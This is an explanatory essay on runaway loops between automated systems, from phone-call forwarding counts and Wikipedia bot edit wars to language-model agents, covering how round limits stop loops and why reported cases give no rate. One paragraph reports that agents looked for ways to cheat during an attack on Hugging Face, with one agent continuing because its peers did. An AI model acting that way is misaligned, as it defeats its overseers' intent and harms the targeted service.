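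Checkers can still be useful. A checker can be reliable for a restricted kind of program, such as simple home-automation rules, or it can warn about every loop it cannot rule out, which will cause some false alarms. Language-model agents pose a more practical difficulty because no short set of rules describes what the model will write next.

### Limits that need no prediction

A limit on an exchange can end a loop that nobody predicted. The operator still needs to know how much the exchange can do before it reaches the limit, but no longer needs to know whether it would stop without one.

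Telephone engineers relied on a count to stop forwarding loops. In 1993, a participant in an online discussion argued that a loop across several switches could not be detected for certain unless the network reported the call's entire path. Al Varney of AT&T, in a message from the same archive as Kantor's, replied that "one doesn't need the path -- just a count". The signals between switches can carry the number of times a call has been forwarded, and a switch usually stops the call after ten forwards.

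A low limit also blocks useful calls. Engineers repaired the San Diego switch by allowing only one forward per call. This ended forwarding loops of every length, but a call forwarded from Alice to her secretary could no longer be forwarded again to Carol's desk.

A record of past calls can cause similar trouble. The open-source telephone software Asterisk prevented loops by ending a call if it was about to dial someone a second time. According to a bug report, this became a problem once people could forward incoming calls by hand, presumably because someone might deliberately send a call back.

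### Systems with different owners

A checker needs the rules on both sides to find a loop in advance. HomeGuard can work because one platform holds all the apps in a home. No single platform held both booksellers' pricing rules, and competitors have little reason to show each other such rules.

Most guidance does not solve the problem of loops between agents that different organisations control. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations that run several language-model agents. It lists conversational loops among the possible failures and warns that a group of individually safe agents may still be unsafe. It recommends testing agents together in stages, starting with simulations. But it assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and leaves separately controlled ones to future work.

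*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents from different organisations. In its example, a seller cuts a price slightly, and many shopping agents switch to that seller at once. The seller's response to the sudden demand then becomes a new signal for all the agents. High-frequency traders already face this kind of feedback, but AI agents could make it fast and widespread in ordinary markets. No single owner could test for it fully, because the effect depends on how everyone else's agents react.

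People can often foresee that a loop is possible, even if they cannot tell which two systems will form it. An owner can prepare by capping the number of rounds on one side, which does not require anyone else's cooperation.

### From simple bots to language-model agents

In the review *Human-machine social systems* (2024), later published as "A new sociology of humans and machines", Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues argue that even simple agents can produce unintended outcomes if they are numerous and depend on each other. Their evidence comes from financial markets, Twitter, Wikipedia and Reddit. They chose these examples to illustrate their approach and did not search the literature systematically. They accept that reverts between Wikipedia bots rarely reflect a direct conflict, although Tsvetkova and Yasseri were among the researchers who first described the bots as fighting.

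These findings may not apply directly to language-model agents. The review describes machines as predictable, persistent and less adaptable than people, and few of the machines it covers use sophisticated machine learning. Language-model agents are much less predictable and can change their approach during a conversation.

Agents also react to far more messages than keyword bots do, which should make loops easier to start. Suppose each bot reacts to a share q of the other bots it might meet, independently of whether they react to it. The chance that two bots can set each other off is then q². If q is 1% for keyword bots and 90% for agents, that is one pair in 10,000 for keyword bots and 81% of pairs for agents. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2023 case in which AI bots meant to improve discussions on an online forum ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the people.

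Shared models are another concern. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, so a weakness in one model could affect all of them at once. Tsvetkova and colleagues want policymakers to encourage diversity for a similar reason. When ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism from Wikipedia, temporarily stopped working, other bots and human editors eventually caught up on the vandalism because they worked in different ways.

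But diversity can also cause loops. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept undoing each other's edits because their rules differed. The two booksellers' price rules also differed. Similar agents are more likely to overload a server together, so a policy that simply demanded more diversity could reduce that problem, but it could also make incompatible rules more likely.

The best reason to expect fewer long loops among language-model agents is that they can recognise a loop and leave it, as most Mythos 5 agents did in the conflict over a shared server. But they don't do this reliably, as the overnight conversations in Anthropic's shop showed.

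Being aware of other agents can even prolong unwanted behaviour. Anderson reports that, in the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. He cautions that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers influenced them. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. He thinks this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate such a spread realistically.

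Models also alter what they pass on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Unlike an exchange between echo servers, which return data unchanged, a conversation between agents can drift towards a topic that ends it or one that keeps it going.

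Simple bots are thus a good guide to how a loop works and a poor guide to how long agents will stay in one.

### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The loops that people write about are probably not typical. *Accidents, Normal* describes the same difficulty with industrial accidents. Investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. After the Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a chemical plant in India killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Each time, the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing.

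Brakes hide software loops in much the same way. A router discarding a circulating packet doesn't make the news the way a book priced at more than $23 million does. Suppose 10,000 loops start, brakes stop 9,900 within a few rounds, and people write about the ten most spectacular of the rest. A reader of those ten accounts might conclude that loops always run out of control, although only 1% did. Slow loops can lead to the opposite error of underestimating how many loops persist. Nobody noticed the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot for more than two years, so others like it may never have been found.

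Dulac and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of safety needs accident rates for a particular activity over the same period. For loops, the rate would be the number that occurred divided by the number of interactions that could have started one. Nobody appears to have published such a rate for bots or language-model agents.

None of the cases gives the chance that an ordinary interaction will turn into a loop. The tests of echo servers show how many pairs can loop if someone sends the right packet. The Wikipedia data give the share of reverts that belonged to repeated exchanges, and the scan of agent projects gives the share whose code contains a loop without an effective limit.

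Companies that already count rounds could estimate that chance for their own systems. AWS, for example, could compare the number of chains that Lambda's loop detection stops with the number that start. It would have to exclude intentional loops, and the result would apply only to the services the detection covers.
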